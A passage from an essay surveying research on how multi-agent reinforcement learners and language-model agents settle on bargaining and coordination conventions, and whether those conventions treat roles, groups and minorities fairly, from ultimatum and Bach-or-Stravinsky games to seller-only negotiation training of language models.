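The likely reason is that the proposer can no longer respond to a refusal. In the original experiment, "I offered 0.3 and the responder demanded 0.5" is a state with its own row in the table, so the proposer can learn to offer 0.5 in that situation. Zheng and colleagues found that this state led directly to the even split more than 70 percent of the time. A proposer that sees only its own last offer is in the same state whether its 0.3 was accepted or refused. The refusal lowers its estimate for offering 0.3 only slightly, so its next offer is probably 0.3 again, in which case the responder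 has given up 0.3 without getting a better offer.

Dropping the partner's last move from the input makes the table smaller and speeds up learning, so a developer can do it without thinking of it as a decision about fairness. In this experiment, it changed a mostly even convention into one that gives the proposer 70 percent.

### Bargaining networks that learn to break off talks

Neural networks trained in self-play have also moved towards fairer offers after refusals. In *Multi-issue Bargaining with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, 2020), one network makes offers on three issues at once and another decides whether to accept them. The value of a deal falls by 5 percent with every round of bargaining. At first the accepting network took whatever it was offered, and the offering network kept most of the value. After about 1,600 rounds of training, the accepting network began to let talks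 break down, and both networks' rewards dropped sharply. The offering network then conceded a larger share.

Chang calls this a non-credible threat, one that a rational player would not carry out because it would lose by doing so. But the breakdowns in self-play may simply have begun as a mistake that the accepting network also made against scripted opponents, when it sometimes held out for a better offer until the deadline passed. The effect on the offering network would be the same, because training lowers the probability of offers that fail, whatever the reason.

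Here the offering network does not need to remember past games, because training stores the effect of past refusals in its parameters. After the developer freezes the network, new refusals no longer change its parameters, but it should keep making the fairer offers, even to a customer who would have accepted less.

### Taking turns

In Bach or Stravinsky, one player always gets more than the other when they meet, so without a coin flip to choose the concert, they can share equally only by taking turns. If they go to Bach in odd rounds and Stravinsky in even ones, they always meet. Together they get 5 a round, the highest possible total, and each averages 2.5. Neither can gain by breaking the pattern alone, because a player who goes to the wrong concert gets 0 instead of 2 or 3.

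People often learn to take turns. Romero and Zhang (2018), in *Normative conflict and history dependence in repeated coordination games*, cite an experiment in which players did so in more than 80 percent of repeated games of this kind. Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues, in *How Individuals Learn to Take Turns*, observed turn-taking in a harder game. Two drivers choose between a freeway and a side road. If both take the freeway, each gets 0. If only one does, that driver gets 300 and the other gets −100. If both take the side road, each gets −200. Each driver does better on the freeway whatever the other does, so both usually started there. After many rounds, pairs often began to alternate, which gives each driver an average of 100 per round. One pair shown in detail needed about 220 rounds to start alternating.

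Their general condition is that alternating beats a shared choice when the two unequal payoffs add up to more than twice the equal one. Here the unequal payoffs add up to 300 − 100 = 200, and twice the equal payoff is 0. Unlike a concert-goer, a driver whose turn it is to take the side road would do better that day by breaking the arrangement and taking the freeway, so the arrangement lasts only if breaking it has consequences later.

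### How identical players can begin

Two players who follow the same strategy and cannot use their role labels can still start taking turns if, like Bhaskar's players, they randomise until they happen to coordinate. Only one of them gets its preferred outcome that first time, and they can use this difference to decide whose turn is next.

How the players should share the later rounds depends on how much they value the future. Let δ be the value of a point in the next round compared with a point now. The player who wins the first meeting is 1 point ahead. If that player gives way in every later round, the other gains δ + δ² + δ³ + … = δ/(1 − δ). When δ is below 1/2, this total is less than 1, so it does not fully compensate the other player for losing the first round. The unique best convention for such impatient players is therefore that the first winner gives way in every later round.

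More patient players can equalise their totals exactly, for example by giving each round to whoever has the lower discounted total so far. With δ at 0.9, the first eight rounds then go to players 1, 2, 2, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2. Strict alternation comes close to equality but leaves the first winner about half a point ahead over the whole relationship. Bhaskar proves that when δ is above 1/2 in an endless game, infinitely many conventions remove the conflict, so the players again face the problem of agreeing on one.

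Players like these pick either concert with probability 1/2 until they meet, so sharing equally requires only one missed round on average. Bhaskar's players know the game and choose the best symmetric strategy in advance, but trained agents have to reach it through small changes that each look like an improvement.

### Selfish learners often stay at one concert

McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, tested whether learners can come to share equally. A player's strategy sets the probability that the player takes each action in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Every so often, a player tries a slightly different strategy. A selfish learner keeps the change only if its own payoff rises.

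In a game with the structure of Bach or Stravinsky, two selfish learners often settled on one player's favourite outcome. They could remember the last round, so a lack of memory does not explain this. If they always go to Bach, player 1 already gets its highest possible payoff. Player 2 would earn more by alternating, but going to Stravinsky slightly more often lowers its payoff because it misses player 1 more often, so it keeps going to Bach.

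McAvoy and colleagues compared selfish learning with a fairness-minded rule. When the two players' payoffs are close, a player using this rule mostly keeps changes that raise their total payoff. When one player is well ahead, it mostly keeps changes that narrow the gap. Pairs reliably learned to alternate if at least one player used the rule, even when the other was selfish.

One fairness-minded player could be enough for a pair to learn to share equally. Suppose the pair is stuck at Bach and player 2 is the fairness-minded one. Skipping some Bach rounds lowers both players' payoffs but narrows the gap between them, so player 2 keeps the change. Once player 2 follows more than three fifths of the rounds at Bach by going to Stravinsky, player 1 earns more in the next round by going there too. To get this far, player 2 has to care about both the total payoff and the gap. A player who cared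 only about the gap could stop when the two never met, since both would then earn 0, while one who cared only about the total would be content with Bach every time.

McAvoy and colleagues then let the learning rules compete, with more successful rules spreading through a population. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rule that favored fairness replaced the selfish one if players had enough time to learn. It did not replace the selfish rule in the concert-like game, although it produced fairer results. Selection in this model depends only on average payoffs, and two selfish learners who always meet at Bach earn as high an average payoff as two who alternate.

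Selfish agents can learn to share equally if they are extremely patient. In *Loss Aversion Fosters Coordination Among Independent Reinforcement Learners*, Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla (2020) studied Q-learners that choose between a large and a small prize and get nothing if they choose the same one. Each agent saw only the outcome of the previous game. In their preliminary results, these agents always learned to take turns if the discount factor was above 0.995, the learning rate was below 0.5 and training lasted for more than 100,000 games, compared with the roughly 25 games that people needed.

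For comparison, a player stuck with 2 in Bach or Stravinsky who could get permanent alternation by missing one round should do so at any discount factor above about 0.78. The much higher figure for the Q-learners suggests that one missed round usually achieves little. The favoured player has to learn a new pattern, whereas the proposer in the ultimatum game can end a run of refusals with a single better offer.

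Gasparrini and Sánchez-Fibla got agents to reach equal results sooner by lowering an agent's reward in proportion to how much less it had earned than the other over the last two games. With this penalty, equal results appeared within 10,000 games at a discount factor of 0.9. However, they measured equality by comparing how many large prizes each agent had won, which gives the same result whether the agents took turns or each had one long winning streak.

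### Equal payoffs without turns

*The Coordination Gap* (Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues, 2026) uses a Honey-Jar Game in which two to ten agents start two steps from a jar. In each round, every agent either moves one step closer or stays put, and the episode ends as soon as any agent reaches the jar. An agent that arrives alone gets 100. If several but not all arrive together, each gets 100/n for n agents in one version and 100/n² in another. If all arrive together, nobody gets anything. The best arrangement is for the agents to take turns winning alone.

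The usual measure, reward fairness, divides the lowest total payoff by the highest. It leaves out agents that earned nothing, because even one of them would bring the score to 0, however evenly the rest shared.

Papadopoulos and colleagues propose six alternation measures. They all slide a window of n episodes along the record, score each window and average the scores. A window scores 1 if every agent wins alone exactly once. The measure that shows the sharpest differences, exclusive alternation, gives each window the score

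w × f / n²,

where w is the number of episodes with a single winner and f is the number of different agents that reached the jar. The table applies both measures to three invented records of two agents, A and B.

| Winners of six episodes | Reward fairness | Exclusive alternation |
|---|---|---|
| **A B A B A B** | 1 | 1 |
| **A A A B B B** | 1 | 0.6 |
| **A A A A A A** | 1 | 0.5 |

The usual measure fails badly in the last row. B never wins, so the calculation leaves B out and gives a perfect equality score based on A alone.

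An alternation score has to be compared with chance, because random play spreads the wins around without any coordination. Papadopoulos and colleagues calculated that when agents move or stay at random, one wins alone in 81.5 percent of episodes with two agents and 19.3 percent with ten. Random play scored 0.651 for exclusive alternation with two agents and 0.183 with ten, so a raw score means little unless we know the number of agents.

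The agents were independent Q-learners with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.999. Some saw only the agents' positions, and others also saw who had won the previous episode. Reward fairness was often above 0.9, but exclusive alternation was lower than under random play for every group size. For agents that saw only positions, it was 20 percent lower with two agents and 92 percent lower with ten. For agents that also saw the last winner, it was 21 percent lower with two agents, 76 percent lower with five and 10 percent lower with ten. In those five-agent groups, reward fairness was 0.96, while exclusive alternation was 0.10, compared with 0.41 for random play.

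Alternation improved early in training, while the agents still made many random moves, then fell below chance as they explored less. In a test with three agents, a neural network scored 0.197, about the same as the table-based learners (0.200) and well below random play (0.545). All the learners in the main experiments used the same settings, so these results show one way training can fail, not that reinforcement learning in general fails at taking turns.

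Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute the poor scores to learners that let the same agents keep winning access to the jar. This fits the result for two agents well. If one agent always wins alone, the score is 0.5, which is 23 percent below chance and close to the 20 percent they measured. With ten agents, a permanent winner would score 0.1, but the measured score was 92 percent below chance, or about 0.014. On average, then, no more than one or two episodes in ten can have had a single winner. In the rest, either several agents must have arrived together or none arrived at all. Arriving together is wasteful, but it can give everyone in the group the same reward, so reward fairness stays high.

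Average payoffs therefore miss the failure in three ways. They don't reflect the order of wins, they count shared arrivals as equality, and in the version used here they exclude anyone who gets nothing. The order matters more to some people than to others. If each side wins a thousand times in a row, the totals are equal in the end, but a buyer whose wins come second and who leaves halfway through has won nothing.

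### What an agent has to remember

A player of Bach or Stravinsky needs to remember only the last round to take turns. It goes to Stravinsky if the players last met at Bach, goes to Bach if they last met at Stravinsky, and picks at random if they failed to meet. Ten agents can take turns by remembering only the last winner if they also share an order, so that agent 4 always goes after agent 3. Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents with memory could have followed such a rule but did not learn it.

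The agents without memory could not have followed perfect rotation, although Papadopoulos and colleagues write that both kinds of agent could represent it. Every episode begins from the same positions, so a finished deterministic policy that sees only positions makes the same moves and produces the same result each time. It would have to randomise or keep learning to produce a different winner. The low scores of these agents thus partly reflect what their developers let them see, as with the proposer that could not see refusals.

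Memory is useful only if the agent also has a reason to let others win. In the honey-jar game, an agent that holds back gets its reward up to n − 1 episodes later, and only if the others hold back in turn. Some training programs leave rewards from the next episode out of their estimates, so the agent gives its next turn zero weight however high its discount factor. Zheng and colleagues' bargaining agents did not have this problem because each update included the value of the next round.

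When stakes are unequal, players need a longer memory to earn equal amounts. Romero and Zhang asked 144 people to play repeated games in which the first player's favourite meeting place paid that player up to five times as much as the second player's favourite paid the second. At a ratio of 2 to 1, taking turns gave the players equal opportunities but unequal earnings. To earn the same, they had to go to the first player's favourite once and the second player's twice in every three rounds. At 5 to 1, the cycle has six rounds. With unequal stakes, players coordinated in fewer than half of the cases. Most of those who succeeded chose equal earnings or a compromise between equality and the highest total, even though equal earnings required the more complicated pattern.

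In the version of Bach or Stravinsky where meeting at Bach pays 4 and 1 and meeting at Stravinsky pays 2 and 2, no amount of memory reconciles the two ideas, because the players can earn the same without failing to coordinate only if both always choose Stravinsky.

A model that bargains for both sides of a marketplace could favour the seller in one deal and the buyer in the next. It would need a record that carries over between conversations, which a model that starts each one afresh does not have. With the symmetric payoffs, a regular customer would usually end up close to the average, but someone who buys once would get 2 or 3 depending on which side the model favoured in the previous customer's deal.

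## Whose preferred convention wins in a population?

Two agents that train together settle on a convention as soon as each has adapted to the other. In a population, an agent meets many partners and gains from adopting a convention only if enough of them already follow it. The convention therefore has to spread, and the number of agents that prefer it affects whether it does.

Suppose a large population plays Bach or Stravinsky in random pairs, with the usual payoffs of 3, 2 and 0. Each agent has its own taste and can't see its partner's. If a proportion x of the population goes to Bach, an agent that prefers Stravinsky earns 2x on average by going to Bach and 3(1 − x) by going to Stravinsky, so it switches to Bach once x is above 3/5. If everyone starts at their favourite concert and more than 60 percent of the population has the same favourite, the rest will switch to it.

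When neither group is that large, no agent switches, because an agent that switched alone would earn less. If the groups are equal, each agent meets a member of the other group half the time and earns 1.5 on average. If everyone shared one convention, even the agents who preferred the other one would earn 2.

### Twenty-four agents and five colours of berry

Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, studied the same problem in a much more complex game, where 24 agents move around a grid with 685 berry plants. The plants come in five colours, with 137 of each at the start. An agent earns a reward of 2 for eating a ripe berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. It can also change the colour of unripe berries, but this takes time it could spend eating. Berries ripen much faster when many others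 share their colour, so everyone eats most when the whole field is one colour, whichever it is. Agents can also zap one another out of the game for 200 of an episode's 8,000 steps.

With two colours and two groups, the game is strategically equivalent to Bach or Stravinsky. Each agent has its own neural network and keeps the same taste throughout training. Taste determines an agent's payoffs, so it works like a fixed role. The population therefore trains without role symmetry, and no agent learns what the game is like for the others.

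When all 24 agents liked the same colour, they planted a lot of it and ate well. When four groups of six preferred different colours, they competed over the planting, zapped one another more and ate less. Köster and colleagues then varied the size of the largest group. Agents ate a lot in seven runs, and in all seven the largest group's colour had spread widely. A large group was necessary for this but did not guarantee it. Even in the successful populations, the share of berries in one colour levelled off at about 58 percent, because each agent then did better by eating and leaving the planting to others.

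In longer runs, the four groups, with 11, 5, 4 and 4 agents, each planted their preferred colour at first. Then the blue group began to plant red, the favourite of the largest group, and later the yellow group did too. Red spread although fewer than half the agents preferred it, probably because the other agents' preferences were split between three colours. Runs with other seeds gave similar results.

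If every agent ate equally many berries from an all-red field, the 11 agents that prefer red would get 2 per berry and the other 13 would get 1, an average of about 1.46. If the field instead rotated through the four favourite colours, every agent would average 1.25. Red therefore gives the higher total payoff and rotation the higher minimum, as with the two concerts when player 1 has more at stake. Each agent switched colours because doing so raised its own reward, not to meet either standard.

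Köster and colleagues also gave the agents a chance to change conventions from one episode to the next. They trained 12 networks, of which five preferred red, three blue, two green and two yellow. They drew each episode's 24 players from these networks at random, with repeats, so some episodes had unusually many players who preferred a particular colour. The agents could have earned more by planting the colour with the most supporters in each episode, which would sometimes have been a colour that fewer of the 12 networks preferred, but they did not learn to do this.

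### Strong tastes and bright colours

An established convention can persist even when every agent prefers a different one. When the field started all yellow, agents with four different preferences left it yellow and ate as much as the game allows. When all 24 agents preferred red, they still made no strong attempt to replace the yellow.

Köster and colleagues prove that a field of one colour is an equilibrium under certain conditions. Let F(m) be the ripening rate of a colour that makes up a share m of the field, and let d be the share that one agent can replant by itself. No agent gains by planting its own favourite if it values that berry less than t times as much as the dominant one, where

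t = [F(1) − F(1 − d)] / F(d).

If F rises with the cube of m and an agent can replant 5 percent of the field, t is about 0.143/0.000125, or roughly 1,100. In most of the experiments, agents valued their favourite only twice as much as other berries. (The cube and the 5 percent are illustrative.)

A small group with a strong preference has more influence before a convention has formed. In another experiment, Köster and colleagues gave 16 agents a reward of 2 for their favourite berry and varied the reward that the other eight got for theirs. When this reward was very high, the smaller group could shift the field towards its own colour. If all agents eat the same number of berries, the minority's colour gives a higher total reward when the minority gets more than 3 for each favourite berry.

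Köster and colleagues compared groups of eight in which every member got a reward of 3 for its favourite colour with a group in which members got between 2 and 5, with the same average. The uniform groups were generally better at establishing their colour, although the researchers had expected a few members with stronger preferences to help a group get started.

The most troubling result for fairness is that, when four groups were equal in size and had equally strong tastes, the brightness of the berries determined which colour spread. Köster and colleagues link this to the way image-processing networks add up their inputs. The agents that like the bright colour then get twice as much reward per berry as the rest, for a reason unrelated to anyone's taste or skill. Like the rounding error in Toribash, the brightness is the same in every run, so it could favour the same group nearly every time.

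### Labels that mean nothing

The groups in the berry game have different preferences. *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model* (Axtell, Epstein and Young, 2000) shows that inequality can also arise between groups whose members differ only in a visible label.

In their model, agents meet in random pairs and each demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of a pie. The bargaining rules are the same as in O'Connor's simulation of majorities and minorities, so both agents get nothing if their demands add up to more than the whole pie. An agent usually makes the best reply to what its last few opponents demanded and occasionally picks a demand at random.

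Without labels, an unequal split cannot become a convention, because two agents have no way to know which of them should ask for 70. An agent that cannot see its role has the same problem. Most populations that come near an even split stay there for a long time, but some get stuck in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state, in which everyone demands either 70 or 30. An agent that has met only these two demands has no reason to try 50, because 50 succeeds against the same opponents as 70 and earns less. In the example Axtell and colleagues show, agents get only about a quarter of the pie on average.

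Axtell and colleagues then gave half of 100 agents a dark label and half a light one. The labels had no bearing on ability, but agents could remember dark and light opponents separately. In some runs, all agents ended up splitting evenly. In one run, after 225 periods, dark agents demanded 70 and light agents 30 when the two groups met, while each group shared equally among its own members. In another, the dark agents also took more from the light agents, who were in conflict with one another too.

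The 70–30 split is an equilibrium, but the even split is more stable in the very long run if agents remember enough, the population is large compared with their memory, and random demands are rare.

Accidental demands upset the 70–30 split more easily than the even split. If each agent remembers 20 opponents, a light agent starting from the even split does better by asking for 30 once at least nine of those opponents were dark agents that demanded 70. Starting from the 70–30 split, a dark agent does better by asking for 50 once only six of its remembered opponents were light agents that demanded 50.

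A population may never reach its very-long-run state, though. Ten unlabelled agents that remembered 13 opponents and chose at random 10 percent of the time took more than 100,000 periods on average to move from the fractious state to even splits. Populations left the state where dark agents dominate so rarely that Axtell and colleagues did not measure how long it takes. The paper illustrates each outcome with a single run from a different random start, so it shows that meaningless labels can produce inequality but not how often they do.

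Later models suggest that unfair conventions are common. In an interview for UCI School of Social Sciences' *The Origins of Unfairness* (2021), O'Connor said that groups without social categories typically end up splitting evenly, while in groups with them one side typically ends up getting more. O'Connor's lecture slides (2025) list three preconditions for unfairness in these models: social categories, behaviour that depends on them, and learning. Training each agent on its own reward, with roles visible, meets all three. If one group is much smaller, the cultural Red King effect that O'Connor described can also disadvantage it.

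A label can also be a pattern of behavior rather than a visible mark. Kamp and Fish (2025), in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality*, model a job market in which firms and equally skilled candidates take turns proposing how to divide the value of a hire. A candidate's "type" is the bargaining strategy it follows. Suppose each round of delay costs 10 percent of the value and each side pays 10 percent to leave and find another match. Their theorem allows an equilibrium in which firms give half the value to one type of candidate and a tenth to another, equally common type. Both types settle at once, because everyone agrees on what each could credibly threaten to do instead. Kamp and Fish also show that in a simplified two-player game, a learning algorithm can reach unequal outcomes depending on its starting point and how it breaks ties.

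### When a label helps to predict behaviour

Labels can also carry real information about a group's average member, which can harm members who differ from that average. *Unequal Norms Emerge Under Coordination Uncertainty in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Gelpi and Cunningham, 2023) studies agents that chop wood or mine stone and sell what they produce to a buyer, which is also a learning agent. A sale succeeds only if the buyer correctly guesses which material the agent is offering. The buyer sees one code for the agent's group and another for the individual. Most members of the Wood group are good at chopping and a minority are good at mining, while the reverse is true of the Stone group.

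Tang and colleagues compared this buyer with one that guessed at random. Minority agents mostly did the work they were good at when the buyer guessed, but with the learning buyer they spent slightly more time on the work they were bad at than on the work they were good at. The learning buyer also raised the majority's rewards and the group's average, but lowered the minority's rewards.

A rough calculation shows why a skilled miner might take up chopping. Skilled work succeeds 95 percent of the time and unskilled work 15 percent, and each sale takes two units of material. The calculation assumes that the learning buyer always guesses "wood" for the Wood group, and it leaves out the other actions in the game.

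| | Average steps per sale |
|---|---|
| **Anyone doing skilled work, random buyer** | 4.1 |
| **Chopper, buyer guesses wood** | 3.1 |
| **Miner who takes up chopping, buyer guesses wood** | 14.3 |
| **Miner who keeps mining, buyer guesses wood** | never sells |

The miner chops because otherwise it would sell nothing. If 80 percent of the group are choppers, the group's average sales per step rise by about 11 percent, although the miners sell less than a third as much as before. A developer who looked only at the group average would see an improvement.

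Each agent had its own code, so the buyer could have avoided this by learning the codes. But minority agents conformed more in larger populations, where the buyer had more agents to tell apart, and they conformed most when they were a small minority of a large population. Tang and colleagues ran 30 simulations for each combination of buyer, population size and majority size, 900 in all, so the average effect is well supported. Conformity varied widely, however, and some minority agents kept to their own skill.

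### Choosing partners by colour

Agents in a population may be able to choose whom they play with, and they may base that choice on a label. In economics, statistical discrimination means judging an individual by a visible trait because that trait has been correlated with the quality of interest.

*Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues, 2021) uses a boat race in which six players pair up to row across a river and eat apples on the other side. A player can paddle, which is fast if its partner paddles too but leaves it worse off if the partner doesn't, or flail, which is slow but safe. Each player is purple or teal and wears a badge that identifies it throughout an episode. The learner trains with other players that have fixed policies. Half always paddle and half always flail, and the researchers varied how closely colour matched behaviour.

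A learner that plays several races has good reason to choose partners by their behaviour rather than their colour. Suppose half the available partners cooperate, and the learner earns 3 for a race with a cooperator and 0 otherwise. Over eight races, a learner that picks by colour and never reacts to behaviour earns 12 on average. One that leaves a partner who doesn't cooperate and tries again earns about 21, and one that also watches how everyone else rows earns 22.5.

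Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues tested what the learners had picked up by introducing them to new players whose colour was unrelated to their behaviour. Their index is positive if a learner pairs by colour more than by behaviour. Random pairing usually gives between −10 and 10, and pairing only by colour gives between 28 and 48. The averages below include learners from communities with every degree of bias.

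| | First race | Last race |
|---|---|---|
| **No memory, 2 races** | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| **No memory, 8 races** | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| **Memory, 2 races** | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| **Memory, 8 races** | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Learners with memory relied less on colour by the last race, while those without it relied on colour more. More races also helped. But even the learners with memory fell far short of pairing by behaviour alone, although they could have observed how everyone rowed. Learners discriminated roughly in proportion to the bias of their training community. The paper's theory had predicted that any detectable bias would make learners rely completely on colour, so small reductions in bias were more useful than expected.

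The other players never adapted, so the experiment shows how agents learn to use a label but not whether the label would eventually become self-fulfilling. That could happen if players of the unpopular colour got fewer chances to row with good partners and so learned less about cooperating.

### Reputation between groups

In a population, bystanders can also see how two agents treat each other and tell others. In *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity*, Smit and Santos (2024) studied which ways of assigning reputations lead to cooperation that is fair to a minority. In their model, one agent decides whether to give up 1 unit of payoff so that another gains 5. An observer then labels the first agent good or bad, and everyone learns the label. Ninety percent of agents belong to one group and 10 percent to the other, and agents can take both reputation and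 group into account.

A social norm here is the rule that the observer applies. Four well-known norms judge a donor as follows:

| Norm | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Stern Judging** | good | bad | bad | good |
| **Simple Standing** | good | bad | good | good |
| **Image Scoring** | good | bad | good | bad |
| **Shunning** | good | bad | bad | bad |

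Observers can use one norm for encounters within a group and another for encounters between groups, which gives 256 combinations. Smit and Santos checked which strategies would be stable under each combination. They measured cooperation by how often donors help, and fairness by dividing the worse-off group's average payoff by the better-off group's.

High cooperation does not guarantee fairness. Under some biased norms, the majority helps only its own members and the minority helps nobody. If the majority is 90 percent of the population and nobody makes errors, donors then help in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent of encounters, but the minority gets no help and the fairness score is 0. Norms that ignore group membership produce high fairness but sometimes little cooperation. The norms that scored best on both measures all used Stern Judging or Simple Standing, both within groups and between them. Some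 used one rule within groups and the other between them, so observers can judge the two kinds of encounter differently without making the outcome unfair.

The majority's behaviour also affects cooperation more than the minority's does. If the majority never helps anyone, the minority cannot sustain cooperation even among its own members, but the majority can still cooperate if the minority never helps.

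Because a stable outcome is useful only if agents can learn to reach it, Smit and Santos trained 50 Q-learners, 45 in the majority and five in the minority, with 50 seeds per condition. Even when the benefit was ten times the cost, some norms that had looked good in theory produced less cooperation, less fairness or both. Stern Judging and its close variants lost very little of either. With smaller benefits, success under Stern Judging depended heavily on how many agents started with the cooperative strategy.

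This remedy requires someone to choose the norm and apply it consistently, which a marketplace could do through its rating system. But the donation game has no conflict over which convention to follow. It tests whether groups help each other equally, whereas a buyer and a seller with good reputations would still have to agree on a price.

### A preference that no single agent shows

Labels can favour one convention over another even when an agent tested alone shows no preference between them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, formed a population of 24 copies of a language model and paired them at random. In each game, two copies each choose a name, usually a single letter. Each gets 100 points if the names match and loses 50 if they don't. The model's parameters never change, so each copy learns only from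 the record of the last five games in its prompt.

Flint Ashery and colleagues tested three Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four populations agreed on a single name, three of them within about 15 rounds. With ten names to choose from, some won far more often than others, although interchangeable names should win equally often. The names that won most often also differed between models. Only two of the models were already more likely to pick certain names in their first choice.

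The clearest test used only two names, Q and M. None of the four models had a statistically detectable preference on its first choice, yet over 40 runs each population favoured one name over the other. The researchers traced this in Llama 3.1 by recording its choices in the first three games:

| | Probability of choosing M |
|---|---|
| **First game** | 50.8% |
| **Second game** | 48.7% |
| **Third game** | 56.3% |

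After one game, the model treats the two names almost identically. It nearly always repeats a name that worked, and after a miss it nearly always switches to the name its partner used. After two misses in a row, however, it favors M. A copy that missed with M and then with Q chooses M 85 percent of the time, while a copy that missed with Q and then with M chooses Q only 45 percent of the time. M therefore appears in slightly more successful games, which leads more copies to choose it again, until all of them do.

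Flint Ashery and colleagues then added copies that always used the losing name, to see how many it would take to overturn a convention. The share needed ranged from 2 to 67 percent, depending on the model and the name. A Llama 3.1 population that began in full agreement on the weaker name drifted to the stronger one without any added copies.

Both players earn the same whichever name wins, so these results are evidence of biased selection, not unfair division. The same bias could become unfair if each name stood for an outcome that one role prefers, such as Bach or Stravinsky, although this experiment did not test that. The experiment also shows that a developer can't rule out bias by asking a single copy of the model for its first choice, and has to test the whole population too.

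### Seven unequal roles

Diplomacy combines many of these difficulties because its seven players control European powers with different positions on the map, and none can get far without cooperation from others. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, a 2021 paper, Anton Bakhtin, David Wu, Adam Lerer and Noam Brown trained an agent entirely through self-play for the version without messages. Its play was incompatible with that of agents first trained on human games. The researchers took this as evidence that Diplomacy has several equilibria and that self-play alone may not produce an agent that does well among people.

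Such a mismatch does not show whether the learned convention is fair to the seven powers. That would require a separate score for each power. Austria might do worse than Turkey because of its position on the map, so a developer should also compare each power's score with its score in games among human-like agents. If a power does much worse under one convention than under the other, the convention would be part of the reason, not just the map.

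## Do language models trained on negotiation treat both sides fairly?

Most of the bargaining agents described so far began with random behaviour, but a language model begins with habits learned from human text, in which people haggle, compromise and split things evenly. If the model favours one side of a negotiation after reinforcement learning, the cause may be those habits or the reinforcement learning itself. Telling the two causes apart requires a score for each role before and after reinforcement learning.

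### Training only the seller

Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained models to sell but never to buy. A seller and a buyer negotiate a contract with seven to ten terms. On some terms, such as price, the two sides always want opposite things. On others, each side's preference is random, and a term may matter much more to one side than to the other, so both can gain by conceding what they care about less. Neither side sees the other's preferences. Each side's score runs from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best.

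Tabacof and Joglekar trained Google's Gemma 4 as the seller, in four sizes from 2.3 to 31 billion parameters. The seller's reward was its own score if there was a deal and −0.3 if there was none, minus small penalties for badly formatted or overlong negotiations, and did not depend on the buyer's score. The buyers were fixed models, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini used during training and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra in the tests. They compared each seller before and after training in the same 1,152 negotiations.

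They first used one learning rate for every size, then tripled it. These are the changes for the two larger models, in negotiations that ended in a deal both before and after training:

| | Seller's score | Buyer's score | Buyer's loss as a share of seller's gain | Sum of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12 billion, shared rate** | +0.065 | −0.057 | 88% | +0.008 |
| **31 billion, shared rate** | +0.078 | −0.072 | 93% | +0.005 |
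| **12 billion, tripled rate** | +0.077 | −0.042 | 55% | +0.035 |
| **31 billion, tripled rate** | +0.080 | −0.039 | 48% | +0.042 |

At the shared rate, the sellers mostly learned to take value from the buyer, and the sum of the scores barely moved. Even on the terms where both sides could have gained, the largest seller gained only 0.016 while buyers lost 0.040. At the tripled rate, the sellers gained at least as much and the buyers lost much less.

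However, this evidence is too weak to justify raising the learning rate to protect buyers. Each figure comes from a single training run, the runs at the tripled rate were about half as long (56 updates instead of 104), and Tabacof and Joglekar chose these measures after seeing the results. The smaller models also don't fit the pattern. In the model with 4.5 billion parameters, buyers lost nothing at the shared rate, but at the tripled rate their losses were over 60 percent of the seller's gains.

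The smallest model, trained at ten times the shared rate, took its entire gain of 0.105 from the buyer. When it failed to reach a deal, it had usually repeated its demands without conceding anything. Counting failed negotiations, its results improved by 0.112 against GPT-5.6-Terra, which belongs to the same family as the training buyers, but did not improve against Claude Sonnet 5. How much a customer loses to such a seller could therefore depend on which company's model negotiates for them.

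### The buyers started ahead

These losses suggest that training in one role made the deals unfair. The scores themselves, as opposed to the changes, suggest something else. Subtracting the seller's average score from the sum gives the buyer's:

| Seller | Seller's score | Buyer's score |
|---|---|---|
| **12 billion, before training** | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| **12 billion, shared rate** | 0.59 | 0.59 |
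| **31 billion, before training** | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| **31 billion, shared rate** | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| **31 billion, tripled rate** | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5, no negotiation training** | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| **GPT-5.6-Terra, no negotiation training** | 0.51 | 0.71 |

Before training, buyers did better than sellers, even when the strongest models were the sellers. Training only the seller, with a selfish objective, closed this gap.

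But nothing in the seller's reward keeps the two sides' scores equal. The largest seller had already gone slightly past equality at the shared rate, and longer training might have taken it further. The scale also measures each side against its own best and worst contracts, much as Demir and colleagues' fairness correction does, so equal scores may not mean equal amounts of money.

### Self-play under three objectives

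Other researchers have trained language models in both roles. In an early example, *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) trained GPT-3.5 on a game called Deal or No Deal. Two players divide five to seven books, hats and balls, and each knows only its own values for them. They exchange messages, then each privately submits a list of the items it wants. If the two lists are complementary, each player scores up to 10 points; otherwise, both get nothing.

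If a player scores X and its partner scores Y, its reward is

X + λY.

With λ = 0 each player is rewarded only for its own points, with λ = 1 both are rewarded for the total, and with λ = −1 one player's gain is the other's loss. Liao and colleagues trained a separate model for each objective. In each training round, two copies of the model played 500 games, which gave 1,000 records, one for each player in each game. The researchers kept the records whose reward was above the average for all players, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated this up to ten times.

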